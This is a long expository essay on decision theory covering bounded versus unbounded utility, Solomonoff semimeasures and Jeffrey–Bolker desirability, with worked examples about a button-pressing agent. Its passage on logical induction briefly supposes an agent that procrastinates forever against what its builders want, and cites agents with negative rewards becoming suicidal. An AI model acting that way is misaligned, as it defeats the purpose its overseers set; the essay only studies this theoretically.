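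Unbounded utility functions on Cantor space need a slightly different treatment, because every computable function there is continuous and therefore bounded. The function that gives 2ⁿ to a first press on day n is unbounded, but no program can compute its value for the history without a press. A program can still confirm that the utility is 2ⁿ once it reads the first press. A second theorem, in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), requires only that arbitrarily high utilities can be confirmed from finite records in this way. For an agent that repeatedly acts and observes, and whose utility depends on its whole sequence of perceptions, every policy then has an infinite or undefined expected utility. It is undefined if finite records can also confirm arbitrarily low utilities. Observation doesn't solve the problem as long as the remaining possibilities include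 arbitrarily high utilities.

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. One is to use an uncomputable utility function, such as the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's perceptions. This function is unbounded, but its average is finite if the i-th program has a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁱ, because complexity grows only about as fast as the number of digits in i. The agent could also consider fewer environments, or care about something other than its perceptions, in which case the theorem does not apply and whether expected utility has a value depends on the utility function. De Blanc thinks that bounded utility may be the simplest solution.

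### Why infinite gambles require a bound

One can also argue for bounded utility without assuming anything about programs. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, but it is natural to require an agent to maximise expected utility in infinite lotteries too. If the agent's utilities have no upper limit, we can construct a lottery whose outcomes are worth at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each outcome adds at least 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* concludes that no agent with unbounded utility can meet this stronger requirement.

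Giving the lottery the value ∞ would violate the Archimedean axiom. Suppose the traveller prefers the lottery to Cardiff, and Cardiff to Amsterdam. The axiom requires some mixture of the lottery and Amsterdam to be worse than Cardiff. But every mixture that gives the lottery positive probability has the value ∞.

Savage's axioms also imply that utility is bounded. As *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains, the first six postulates are enough to represent preferences by expected utility when acts have finitely many consequences. The bound comes from the seventh postulate, P7, which compares an act with each consequence of another act.

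Suppose utility has no upper limit, and divide the states into events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Let f be the act that yields consequences worth 2, 4, 8 and so on in these events. If we replace all consequences after the first n with one worth 0, we get an act worth n that is no better than f. So f is better than getting any one consequence for certain. Now let g be the same act as f but with a better consequence in the first event, so that g is better than f. But f is better than each consequence of g, so P7 implies that f is at least as good as g, which is a contradiction. A similar argument rules out utilities with no lower limit.

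The proof assumes that the agent considers infinitely many events possible and that there is an act for every assignment of consequences to states. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) identifies both as features of Savage's framework. In 1970, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that his own conditions for expected utility also imply upper and lower bounds on utility, as *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) reports.

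### A lottery better than itself

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a short proof that uses neither numbers for utilities nor Savage's acts. Suppose there is a baseline outcome X₀, a better outcome X₁, and further outcomes X₂, X₃, … such that each Xₙ is worse than an even chance of Xₙ₊₁ or X₀. Each outcome is then more than twice as good as the last, relative to the baseline. Consider the lottery

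L = 1/2 X₁ + 1/4 X₂ + 1/8 X₃ + ….

Suppose we replace each Xₙ in the lottery L with an even chance of Xₙ₊₁ or X₀. Each replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery should be better than L. It gives X₀ with probability 1/2, X₂ with probability 1/4, X₃ with probability 1/8, and so on. If we then replace X₀ with X₁, which is another improvement, we get L again, so L is better than itself.

The argument assumes dominance, the principle that a lottery improves if some of its parts improve and none gets worse, even if the lottery has infinitely many parts. Christiano later became more sympathetic to giving up dominance, and derived another impossibility result from a principle he found more secure: an agent that is indifferent between X and each of several lotteries is also indifferent between X and any mixture of them.

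Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show how such preferences can lead to bad choices. Lin values money linearly and owns a St Petersburg ticket, A. Someone across town offers to give her $100 and another St Petersburg ticket, B, based on a different coin, in exchange for A. The trip costs only $50, so she sets off. On arrival she learns that B has paid $16. A is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the trade and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever B had paid, so the trip was certain to leave her worse off than staying at home.

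Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. This principle applies when the states are divided into countably many events, each with positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another given each event, the principle requires that it be at least as good overall, and if it is also better given at least one event, that it be better overall. Given any particular result for A, Lin prefers B, and given any particular result for B, she prefers A, so the principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other. Replacing "countably many" with "finitely many" gives a principle equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle.

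Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting the finite principle support the countable one equally well. People who violate either can end up with a strategy certain to turn out worse than another they could have chosen, and may pay to avoid information. They may also reject the advice of a friend who shares their values and knows more than they do. This is a good argument against anyone who accepts expected utility for finite gambles for these reasons but makes an exception for infinite ones.

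The principle does not quite require utilities to be bounded real numbers. Russell and Isaacs prove that, for complete and transitive preferences over lotteries with countably many outcomes, the corresponding version of Independence holds if and only if the preferences satisfy ordinary Independence and no infinite sequence of lotteries keeps at least doubling in value relative to a baseline.

An agent that ranks lotteries by the expected share of surviving forest, and uses the expected share of surviving paintings only to break ties, meets both conditions. Like the earlier agent that put forests before paintings, it has no real-valued utility function. In general, the permitted utilities are sequences of bounded real numbers, possibly of transfinite length, compared in dictionary order. Over an endless series of days, an agent may give each day's happiness absolute priority over the next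 day's, but it may not give each day absolute priority over all earlier days, because then no day would have the highest priority.

### What a bound costs

Any unbounded utility function can be compressed into a bounded one without changing the order of the worlds. For example, we can replace the utility 2ⁿ of a first press on day n with 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. Later presses are still better, but the expected utility is now finite under every prior. Requiring a bound therefore restricts how an agent can rank gambles, but not how it can rank worlds.

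The restriction can still be severe. Suppose that saving n lives has utility n/(n + 1,000,000), which is always below 1. Saving a billion lives for certain has a utility of about 0.999, so the agent will prefer it to a 99.8 percent chance of saving any larger number. Replacing 1,000,000 with a trillion in the formula would remove this example, but a similar one would arise with larger numbers.

Ord objects that bounding utility to avoid a technical problem about infinity changes our values even in finite cases. Vann McGee makes a similar objection about a person's own future. If utility is bounded and a chocolate bar today always adds the same amount of it, then there is some future date such that the person should give up a thousand years of utter happiness from that date for a chocolate bar today. Russell and Isaacs also discuss Methuselah, an example from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne.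 For any positive probability p, however small, there is some number of years such that he prefers a chance p of living that much longer to a dollar for certain. His preferences seem coherent, but if no finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar, his utility has no bound. Such cases make Russell and Isaacs unsure whether to accept their own principle.

Unbounded utility also has consequences that many people reject. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that if utility is unbounded, then for any positive probability there is a prize so good that one should trade a long and happy life for a gamble that yields the prize with that probability and death otherwise. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* replies that this does not rule out infinite utilities, because no prize can justify the gamble if a long and happy life has infinite utility and nothing is better. In *On two arguments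 for fanaticism*, Russell defines fanaticism as the view that for every good outcome, a tiny chance of some enormous good is better.

Russell and Isaacs distrust intuitions about such gambles because people are bad at judging large numbers. In one experiment, people were willing to pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000. But this weakness is also a reason to distrust our confidence about Methuselah, whose preferences involve enormous numbers of years.

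### Weakening other requirements

*Utility need not be bounded* argues that Savage's axioms are at fault and proposes revising them so that fewer acts need a value. The proposal follows the definition of an integral, which starts with simple functions, extends to others by taking limits, and leaves some functions without an integral. The theory allows acts of infinite utility, such as the St Petersburg gamble, but gives them a lesser status. It excludes wilder gambles, such as the two-sided version, from the start.

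A commenter objects that a theory of preference should not ignore the excluded gambles, because people can take them seriously and have preferences about them. The reply is that those preferences cannot satisfy Savage's axioms either. This reply seems fair for Savage's theory, which requires an act for every function. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory allows unbounded utilities, as long as each proposition's utility is finite, because it does not let anyone construct gambles at will. But an agent with the Solomonoff prior cannot avoid infinite gambles this way. By de Blanc's second theorem, every policy it could follow is such a gamble if its utility is unbounded in the sense the theorem describes.

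Ord would keep unbounded utility and use hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities. An infinite sequence of real numbers represents a hyperreal number, and two sequences represent the same number if the set of places where they agree is large according to a chosen free ultrafilter. The value of an infinite sum is the number that its sequence of partial sums represents. The partial sums of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3, …, which represent an infinite number that Ord calls ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … is exactly 2ω, so infinite totals can differ. Expected utilities can differ in the same way, and a half chance of an infinitely valuable gamble is worth half as much as the gamble.

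This gives up the Archimedean axiom, and some values depend on the ultrafilter. The partial sums of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … are 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so this sum is 1 if the set of odd numbers is large and 0 if the set of even numbers is large. Ord counts a claim as definitely true only if it holds for every ultrafilter. It is therefore indeterminate whether the two-sided series is greater than 0.

Russell and Isaacs argue against every theory that gives a St Petersburg ticket an infinite value of this kind. The ticket always pays a finite amount, so any outcome better than every finite amount is certain to be better than whatever the ticket pays. An outcome worth ω would therefore be better than a ticket worth ω, even though the two have the same value. One can avoid this by denying that any outcome could be worth ω, but then the ticket has a value that no possible world could have.

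### Programs that stop

Even if utility is bounded, the Solomonoff prior does not quite define an average over infinite sequences. Some programs print a finite string and then print nothing more, either because they halt or because they run forever without further output. Such a program adds to the weight of the string but not to that of any longer string. The prior is therefore a semimeasure ν, which satisfies

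ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1)

for each finite string x, where ν(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. The difference between the two sides is the semimeasure loss at x.

Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the empty string has probability 1 and every string of length n ≥ 1 has probability 2^−(n+1). The strings 0 and 1 have probability 1/4 each, so half the probability is missing at the first digit. No more goes missing after that, and the digits behave like fair coin tosses.

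We cannot remove the programs that stop, because no algorithm can identify them all. We could instead divide the probabilities of the possible next digits by their sum, so that they add up to 1. This method is called Solomonoff normalisation, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe a benefit of it in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose that an adversary chooses some digits of a sequence, and a fixed program determines the others from what came before. The normalised prior learns to predict the digits that the program determines, whereas the original prior can fail to do so even if each of these digits merely repeats the one before. There are other ways to redistribute the missing probability, however, and none seems to be canonical.

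Wyeth and Hutter's more general theory extends the domain to include both finite and infinite histories. They prove that exactly one probability measure on this larger domain fits the semimeasure, if we read ν(x) as the probability that a history begins with x, whether or not it ends. The probability of the finite history x is then the loss at x. In the example, the empty history has probability 1/2, and the infinite histories together have the other 1/2.

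If the missing probability is the chance that the history ends or the agent dies, the agent needs a utility for each finite history. Its expected utility is then an ordinary average over the larger domain that includes these histories.

Alternatively, the missing probability may reflect ignorance about how the history continues. The agent then has a whole set of probability measures on infinite histories, one for each way to distribute the missing probability among the continuations. In the example, the first digit could be 1 with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. To get a single number, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a utility function u that is never negative is

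∫ ν(u ≥ b) db,

where b runs from 0 to infinity and ν(u ≥ b) is the semimeasure of the set of histories with utility at least b. If u is 1 when the first digit is 1 and 0 otherwise, this set has semimeasure 1/4 for every b between 0 and 1, so the integral is 1/4. For bounded functions, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility that any measure in the set allows. It thus assumes that each interrupted history continues in the worst way.

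Wyeth and Hutter's proof that a best policy exists requires the utility function to be continuous on the larger domain. This means that as we read more of an infinite history, the utilities of all possible continuations of the part we have read, including those that end, approach the utility of the whole history. With finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, every continuous utility function is bounded, so de Blanc's problem cannot arise.

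### A perilous environment

The best action can differ between the two interpretations. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, the agent chooses action 1 or action 2 at each step and receives a reward equal to the action's number. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. Each time the agent chooses action 2, the interaction has a 1/2 chance of ending before the reward arrives.

Always choosing action 1 is safe and yields 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 receives the reward at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ. If the end of the interaction is death and the rewards simply stop, this policy is worth

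2 · 1/4 + 2 · 1/16 + 2 · 1/64 + … = 2/3,

so the safe policy is better.

If the missing probability is interpreted as ignorance, the history goes on, and the worst possible reward at each later step is 1, because the environment has no reward of 0. The agent is therefore sure of at least 1 in total. At each step t it gets an extra 1 · 2⁻ᵗ with probability at least 2⁻ᵗ, which adds 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. The risky policy is now worth 4/3, more than the safe one. With Solomonoff normalisation, the interaction never ends, and the risky policy yields a reward of 2 at every step.

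| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |
| Solomonoff normalisation | 1 | 2 |

The pessimistic Choquet integral favours the risky policy because even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, while death gives none. If a reward of 0 were possible, the worst continuation would be as bad as death, and the risky policy would be worth 2/3 on both interpretations. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations always agree when rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward.

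The death interpretation also makes the choice depend on where we put the zero of the reward scale. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the actions yield 0 and 1. The safe policy is then worth 0 and the risky one 1/3, so the ranking reverses. This shift lowers the utility of a long life by more than that of a short one, so it is not one of the changes of scale that utility theory allows. If all rewards are negative, an early death limits the agent's losses, and Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work in which such agents are suicidal. Someone who adopts the death interpretation therefore has to decide how good each finite history is, rather than leave that to an arbitrary choice of zero.

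Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability usually matches a chance of death. They also admit that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a normalisation with a philosophical justification. The death interpretation is more flexible in one respect, because it allows death to be better or worse than every way of surviving. No Choquet integral of a utility function on infinite histories can represent all such preferences.

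The Choquet integral has a computational advantage. A program can approximate the probabilities in the Solomonoff prior only from below, by finding more and more programs that print a given string. Raising these probabilities never lowers the Choquet integral of a nonnegative utility function. If the utility function is also continuous and lower semicomputable, a program can therefore approximate both the integral and the value of the best policy from below. On the death interpretation, this can fail if some rewards are negative, because discovering that the interaction is more likely to continue may lower the expected utility.

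This does not make the best policy computable, because a program can produce estimates that rise towards each policy's value but may never be able to determine how close they are. Earlier approximations to Hutter's agent AIXI already work under a weaker condition, in which the estimates converge but may go up and down along the way, so the new result does not directly improve them.

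## Can utility be assigned to propositions instead of worlds?

An agent needs a utility for each possible world to calculate an expected utility over worlds. In 1965, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a theory that instead assigns utilities to propositions, such as "I go to Cardiff", which leave most facts about the world open. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the theory's axioms and main theorem. He developed the mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and applied it to Jeffrey's theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

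### Desirability

Savage treated a refreshing swim with friends as a consequence with a value of its own. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that the value of a swim depends on what else might happen, such as the swimmer getting cramp and drowning.

Jeffrey called the value of a proposition its desirability. If A and B are incompatible, the desirability of "A or B" is

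Des(A or B) = (P(A) · Des(A) + P(B) · Des(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

This is the average of the two desirabilities, weighted by the probabilities of A and B given that one of them is true. Suppose a swim with cramp has desirability 2 if the swimmer survives and −1,000 if not, and one cramp in a hundred is fatal. "I swim and get cramp" then has desirability 0.99 · 2 − 0.01 · 1,000 = −8.02. If a swim without cramp has desirability 10, and one swim in ten leads to cramp, "I swim" has desirability 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 8.02, or about 8.2.

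The 10 is also an average, because the water may be warm or cold. Desirability depends on beliefs as well as tastes at every level of detail. So when the traveller learns that her brother may be at sea, "I go to Cardiff" can stay in the domain, and its desirability falls from 1 to 0.6.

Acts are propositions as well. They differ from other propositions only in that the agent can make them true.

### Propositions without end

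A Boolean algebra of propositions contains the negation of each member and the disjunction ("A or B") of any two. If worlds differ only in whether it rains and whether the agent presses a button, the algebra has 16 members. Four of these, such as "it rains and the agent presses", are the worlds. They are called atoms because no proposition in the algebra is more specific except the impossible one.

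Bolker's theorem requires an atomless algebra, in which we can divide every proposition except the impossible one into two more specific possibilities. No proposition in such an algebra is a world, because a world is too specific to divide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the requirement by arguing that we can divide any proposition, however detailed, according to how some coin would land if tossed.

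The algebra must also be complete, meaning that it contains the disjunction of every set of its propositions, even an infinite set. In Broome's example, each proposition is that an unknown number from 0 to 1 lies in some set, and two sets give the same proposition if they differ only by a set of length zero. "The number is below 1/2" divides into "below 1/4" and "between 1/4 and 1/2", and each of these divides again, without end. But "the number is exactly 1/3" counts as the impossible proposition, because a single point has length zero.

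### The axioms

The agent ranks every proposition except the impossible one. The ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies three further axioms:

- Averaging: if A and B are incompatible and A is better than B, then "A or B" is worse than A and better than B. If A and B are equally good, "A or B" is as good as each of them.
- Impartiality: suppose A and B are incompatible and equally good, and C is incompatible with both and either better or worse than they are. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C", the same holds when any other proposition incompatible with both A and B replaces C.
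- Continuity: suppose each proposition in an infinite sequence implies the next, and A is the disjunction of them all. If A ranks strictly between two other propositions, so do all members of the sequence from some point on. The same holds if each proposition follows from the next and A, their conjunction, is possible.

Averaging is much weaker than Independence because propositions can't be mixed in arbitrary proportions. In a disjunction, each proposition keeps the probability the agent already gives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Averaging does not directly conflict with the popular choices in Allais's ticket draw.

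The Impartiality axiom lets us test whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose A and B both have desirability 0, and C has desirability 1 and probability 0.1. If A also has probability 0.1, "A or C" has desirability 0.5. If B has probability 0.3, "B or C" has desirability only 0.25, because C makes up a smaller part of it. The two disjunctions are equally good only if A and B are equally probable, and the axiom requires the result of the test to be the same whichever C we use. Jeffrey admitted that he included the axiom "because we need it". Broome thinks it is unsatisfactory to justify an axiom by the theory it is supposed to support, but adds that Savage's P4 has the same defect.

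Bolker proved that if preferences on a complete atomless algebra satisfy these axioms, a probability function and a desirability function represent them. Every proposition in the ranking has positive probability, because if B had probability zero, "A or B" would be as desirable as A, which would violate Averaging whenever A was better than B.

### One ranking, two sets of beliefs

Savage's postulates determine an agent's probabilities uniquely. Bolker's axioms usually don't. Suppose we set the desirability of the necessarily true proposition at 0, and choose a number c for which 1 + c · Des(A) is positive for every A. We can then replace

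P(A) by P(A) · (1 + c · Des(A)), and Des(A) by Des(A) / (1 + c · Des(A)),

and the new numbers represent the same preferences. We can also multiply all the desirabilities by any positive number.

For example, suppose dry and wet weather each have probability 1/2, with desirabilities 1 and −1, and every other proposition's desirability lies between them. With c = 1/2, dry weather gets probability 3/4 and desirability 2/3, while wet weather gets probability 1/4 and desirability −2. The average desirability is still 0, and the ranking of propositions doesn't change. We therefore can't tell from the agent's preferences whether it considers dry weather more probable than wet or equally probable.

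Savage could settle the matter by asking whether the agent would rather stake a prize on dry or on wet weather. Jeffrey's agent has no preferences about such bets unless it thinks someone might offer them. The probabilities are unique if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any nonzero c then makes 1 + c · Des(A) negative for some A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this lack of uniqueness may be a main reason why economists have largely ignored the theory. James Joyce thinks the theory is right not to derive unique beliefs from preferences, and notes that one can add axioms about which propositions the agent considers more probable. Richard Bradley obtains uniqueness by adding conditional propositions ("if A, then B") to the algebra.

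Broome found that the extra freedom causes trouble when we combine several people's preferences. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if each person's preferences and society's preferences all satisfy expected utility theory, and society's respect the Pareto principle, then social utility can be the sum of individual utilities. In Jeffrey–Bolker theory, this can fail. Broome's counterexample has two people and four possibilities, which we can divide further without affecting anyone's preferences:

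| Possibility | Probability for each person | Desirability for the first person | Desirability for the second person | Social probability | Social desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | −1 | −1 | 1/4 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −1 | 1 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1 | −1 | 3/8 | 0 |

The proposition "1 or 2" has desirability −1 for the first person and 0 for the second, and "1 or 4" has the reverse. The two people's desirabilities add up to −1 for each proposition, but the social desirabilities are −2/3 and −2/5. In general, if the two people's desirabilities are x and y, the social desirability is 2(x + y)/(4 + x − y). This rises with both x and y, so it satisfies the Pareto principle, but Broome proves that no permitted rescaling turns it into a sum of the individual desirabilities.

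To recover Harsanyi's theorem, Broome assumes that everyone's desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. He also assumes that for every proposition and every person, some other proposition is as good for that person and neutral for everyone else. He finds this implausible, because it would require something as bad for one person as nuclear war but neutral for everyone else. Broome needs these strong assumptions for the theorem about society, not for Jeffrey–Bolker theory itself. He takes them as a sign that Harsanyi's result may depend on asking people to rank gambles that could never take place.

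### Demski's case for propositions

Abram Demski uses Jeffrey–Bolker theory in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* to oppose a view he calls reductive utility. It has three tenets:

1. The possibilities an agent considers are, more or less, complete physical configurations of the universe.
2. The agent's preferences come from a utility function on these worlds.
3. The utility function is computable.

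If the first two tenets are right, an agent that cares about beauty needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of particles. And once the agent knows the whole physical configuration, it can't be uncertain how good the world is, so any moral facts would have to follow from the physical ones.

Demski starts from the agent instead. The agent's beliefs are about whatever it can think about, and tables are as legitimate a subject as quarks because it infers both from experience. It also assigns expected values directly to propositions about these things, so no complete worlds have to exist. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have even approximate utility functions, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

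The tenets are separable, since one can reject computability and still assign utility to worlds, or assign it to propositions without objecting to computable utility functions. Demski later admitted that he had combined them into a false dichotomy for illustration. His more careful claim is that an uncomputable utility function seems strange if an agent has to evaluate worlds with it, but natural if the agent only has to keep its expectations about propositions coherent.

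### The button, day by day

No program can compute Demski's button function on every history, but estimating desirability is easier. Suppose the agent thinks the first press will come on day n with probability 2^−(n+1), and that there is a 1/2 chance it will never come. After k days without a press, the remaining possibilities have these probabilities:

- a press on some later day: 2^−(k+2) + 2^−(k+3) + … = 2^−(k+1);
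- no press ever: 1/2.

Given that the agent has waited k days, the probability that it will ever press is therefore 2^−(k+1) / (2^−(k+1) + 1/2) = 1/(1 + 2ᵏ). A press is worth 10 and never pressing −10, so desirability falls quickly:

| Days without a press | Chance of any press | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

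On the first morning, "I press today" has desirability 10 and "I wait today" has desirability of about −3.3, so the agent presses, without having to determine the utility of a complete history.

The utility function on histories is discontinuous at 000…, but these preferences can still satisfy Bolker's Continuity axiom. The conjunction of the propositions "no press in the first k days" is "no press ever", and their desirabilities approach −10 as k grows, as the axiom requires. Histories with a very late first press are close to 000… in Cantor space, but they have too little probability to keep the average utility high.

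This depends on giving "no press ever" a positive probability. If the agent is certain that it will press eventually, waiting always has desirability 10, and it has no reason to press today. (The bare button universe also has too few propositions for Bolker's theorem, because "no press ever" would be an atom. Adding a daily coin toss solves that.)

Demski says this example shows how to update discontinuous preferences, not how to solve the logical problem behind the procrastination paradox. An agent that reasons about its own source code can't simply look up the chance that it will ever press the button.

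### Estimates without a function

For such an agent, Demski uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. For instance, it might give probability 1/10 to the claim that some very distant digit of π is 7. The probabilities can be thought of as market prices for tickets that each pay 1 if a claim is true. The prices change as the method finds more proofs. They are acceptable if no trader who follows an efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

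Demski would have the agent estimate utility in this way too. The agent needs no utility function, and it may revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit. An agent with the original button preference presses the button immediately if it has any doubt that it will press it later.

The method is less reliable when delay has a benefit. Suppose a press on day n is worth 10 − 1/n, and never pressing is still worth −10. On day 10, pressing is worth 9.9. If the agent thinks there is only a 0.0001 chance that waiting will lead to no press at all, waiting is worth at least

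0.9999 · (10 − 1/11) − 0.0001 · 10 ≈ 9.907,

so it waits. An agent that gives "no press ever" a positive probability and updates on a fixed prior will lose confidence as the days pass and eventually press. Logical induction doesn't guarantee this, because it need not converge to the truth about uncomputable questions, such as whether a program halts. Demski accepts that an agent based on it could procrastinate forever while coherently believing that it will stop. He regards this as a possible alignment problem, since people who built such a system might strongly object to what it does.

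### Kosoy's objections

In her review of Demski's essay, Kosoy objects that Jeffrey–Bolker theory doesn't specify the language in which the agent forms propositions. A complete proposal would also need an account of how observations change desirabilities and a proof that the resulting agent behaves well. She adds that infra-Bayesian physicalism deals with changing descriptions of the world without giving up utility functions.

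The choice of language matters for the same reason as the choice of encoding. Assigning a value to "the agent presses at some time" is trivial if the agent's language has it as a basic proposition, but a language that describes only single days and finite combinations of them doesn't contain that proposition.

Kosoy also doubts that desirabilities are often computable when the utility function isn't. Suppose a device picks a random program by tossing a coin for each digit, runs it, and presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. This process is easy to simulate. We can also calculate the probability of any n-day record by trying all 2ⁿ strings of n digits, because the program can read at most n digits in n steps.

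But the probability that the device ever presses is the probability that a random program halts. This number, called Chaitin's constant and written Ω, is uncomputable, because knowing its first n binary digits would let us solve the halting problem for all programs of n digits or fewer. We could run all programs in parallel and add up the probabilities of those that halted, until the total passed the number given by those digits. Any program of n digits or fewer that was still running would then never halt, because halting would add at least 2⁻ⁿ to the total and push it above Ω.

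With utilities 10 and −10, the desirability at the start is 20Ω − 10, so no program can approximate it to any required precision. Evaluating propositions instead of worlds doesn't avoid this problem.

The agent could escape by giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countably infinite disjunction of incompatible propositions is the sum of their probabilities. It could then give "the device presses at some time" a convenient probability q above Ω and calculate all later desirabilities from q. But the extra probability q − Ω would belong to a press on no particular day, much like the press on a nonstandard "day" in the procrastination paradox. This assignment would also violate Continuity, because desirability would level off above −10 after many days without a press.

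Kosoy's example is a strong reply to the claim that coherent expectations are easy to compute. Demski can still argue that an agent should use fallible estimates when it can't compute exact ones, and logical induction is a theory of such estimates. Kosoy remains unconvinced that logical induction solves the problem.

### Are the worlds really gone?

We can construct worlds from any Boolean algebra of propositions, even one without atoms, by defining a world as a consistent assignment of "true" or "false" to every proposition. Marshall Stone proved in the 1930s that these assignments form a compact space, in which each proposition corresponds to the set of assignments that make it true. These sets are exactly the ones that are both open and closed. Pivato and Vergopoulos used the same construction to build new states from observable events.

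In the button universe, the propositions about finitely many days form a countable atomless algebra, because any consistent proposition can be made more specific by adding what happens on another day. Each consistent assignment of truth values to all these propositions corresponds to an infinite binary sequence, so the space of assignments is Cantor space.

Every countable atomless algebra yields Cantor space. To show this, we list its propositions as A₁, A₂, A₃, … and repeatedly divide the necessarily true proposition into more specific parts. At stage n, we use Aₙ to divide each part in two. If a part is inconsistent with Aₙ or with its negation, we divide it in two some other way, which is possible because the algebra has no atoms. After stage n there are 2ⁿ parts, and Aₙ is a disjunction of some of them. The parts therefore correspond to the cylinder sets of binary strings of length n.

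Bolker's algebras are complete, so they cannot be countable. The algebra of propositions about finitely many days contains "the first press is on day n" for each n, but not the infinite disjunction "the agent presses at some time". The smallest complete algebra that extends it makes this disjunction necessarily true, and "no press ever" impossible, because any finite record without a press is compatible with a later press.

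That completion still has no atoms, but it can't have a countably additive probability that is positive for every possible proposition, as Bolker's theorem requires. Suppose it did. We can list the possible finite-day propositions and, for each n, choose a more specific one that entails the nth and has probability below 2⁻ⁿ/10. Every possible proposition is compatible with at least one of those we chose, so their disjunction is necessarily true and has probability 1. But by countable additivity, the disjunction's probability is at most the sum of theirs, which is less than 1/10.

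We can build an algebra of Bolker's kind from a probability measure on infinite histories that gives each single history probability zero, by treating events as the same proposition if they differ only with probability zero. This is the same kind of algebra as Broome's sets of numbers. It has 2ᶜ consistent assignments of truth values, far more than there are binary sequences, and nobody can explicitly describe any of them.

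But we don't need these strange worlds to recover a utility function. Broome specifies the desirabilities in his examples by averaging an ordinary function over sets of numbers, where each number represents a world. By the Radon–Nikodym theorem, a standard result about measures, such a function exists for every desirability function on this algebra. Changing the function on any set of probability zero leaves all the averages the same, so no single world has a definite utility. Jeffrey–Bolker theory therefore still allows utility functions on worlds, but it doesn't need them to state preferences, and it doesn't determine any of their values that no preference depends on.

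Demski compares removing worlds to point-free topology, which studies open sets and their relations without assuming that they consist of points. A commenter objected that the resemblance is superficial. In point-free topology, a continuous function from one space to another becomes a rule that assigns an open set of the first space to each open set of the second. A point-free utility function would therefore assign to each open set of numbers, such as those above 0, the proposition that utility lies in that set. Jeffrey's function goes in the other direction, from propositions to numbers.

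The commenter thought the important difference from von Neumann and Morgenstern was that Jeffrey's agent has a fixed prior and can compare only the distributions it gets by conditioning that prior on propositions. Demski answered that the axioms don't assume this prior, since Bolker's theorem derives probability and desirability together. The commenter seems right about the formal analogy. The point-free approach and Jeffrey's are alike only in that neither starts from points. In the button example, the point-free function would map the set of numbers above 0 to the proposition "the agent presses at some time", while Jeffrey's function gives that proposition the single value 10.

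### Savage and Jeffrey–Bolker compared

Herrmann, Mohseni and ben_levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, compare the two theories by two standards. Richness requires a theory to include every proposition the agent can consider, including propositions about itself. Austerity requires it to leave out whatever the agent considers impossible. They argue that Savage's theory fails richness because it assigns no probabilities to the agent's own acts, and austerity because it requires the agent to rank acts the agent thinks impossible, such as controlling whether there is a nuclear attack by flipping a coin. The second objection also applies to Savage's constant acts.

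| | Savage | Jeffrey–Bolker |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent ranks | every function from states to consequences | propositions with positive probability |
| What has a probability | sets of states | propositions, including the agent's acts |
| What has a basic value | consequences | no proposition in particular |
| Probabilities derived from preferences | unique | unique if desirability has no upper or lower limit |
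| Limits on utility | bounded | may be unbounded |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates another difference between Savage's and Jeffrey's theories with someone deciding whether to give up smoking. She is naturally uncertain about how long she will live, but lifespan can't be a state in Savage's theory, because states must be independent of her acts and smoking shortens lives. She has to use states such as how her body reacts to smoke. In Jeffrey's theory, she can use the probability of a long life given that she gives up.

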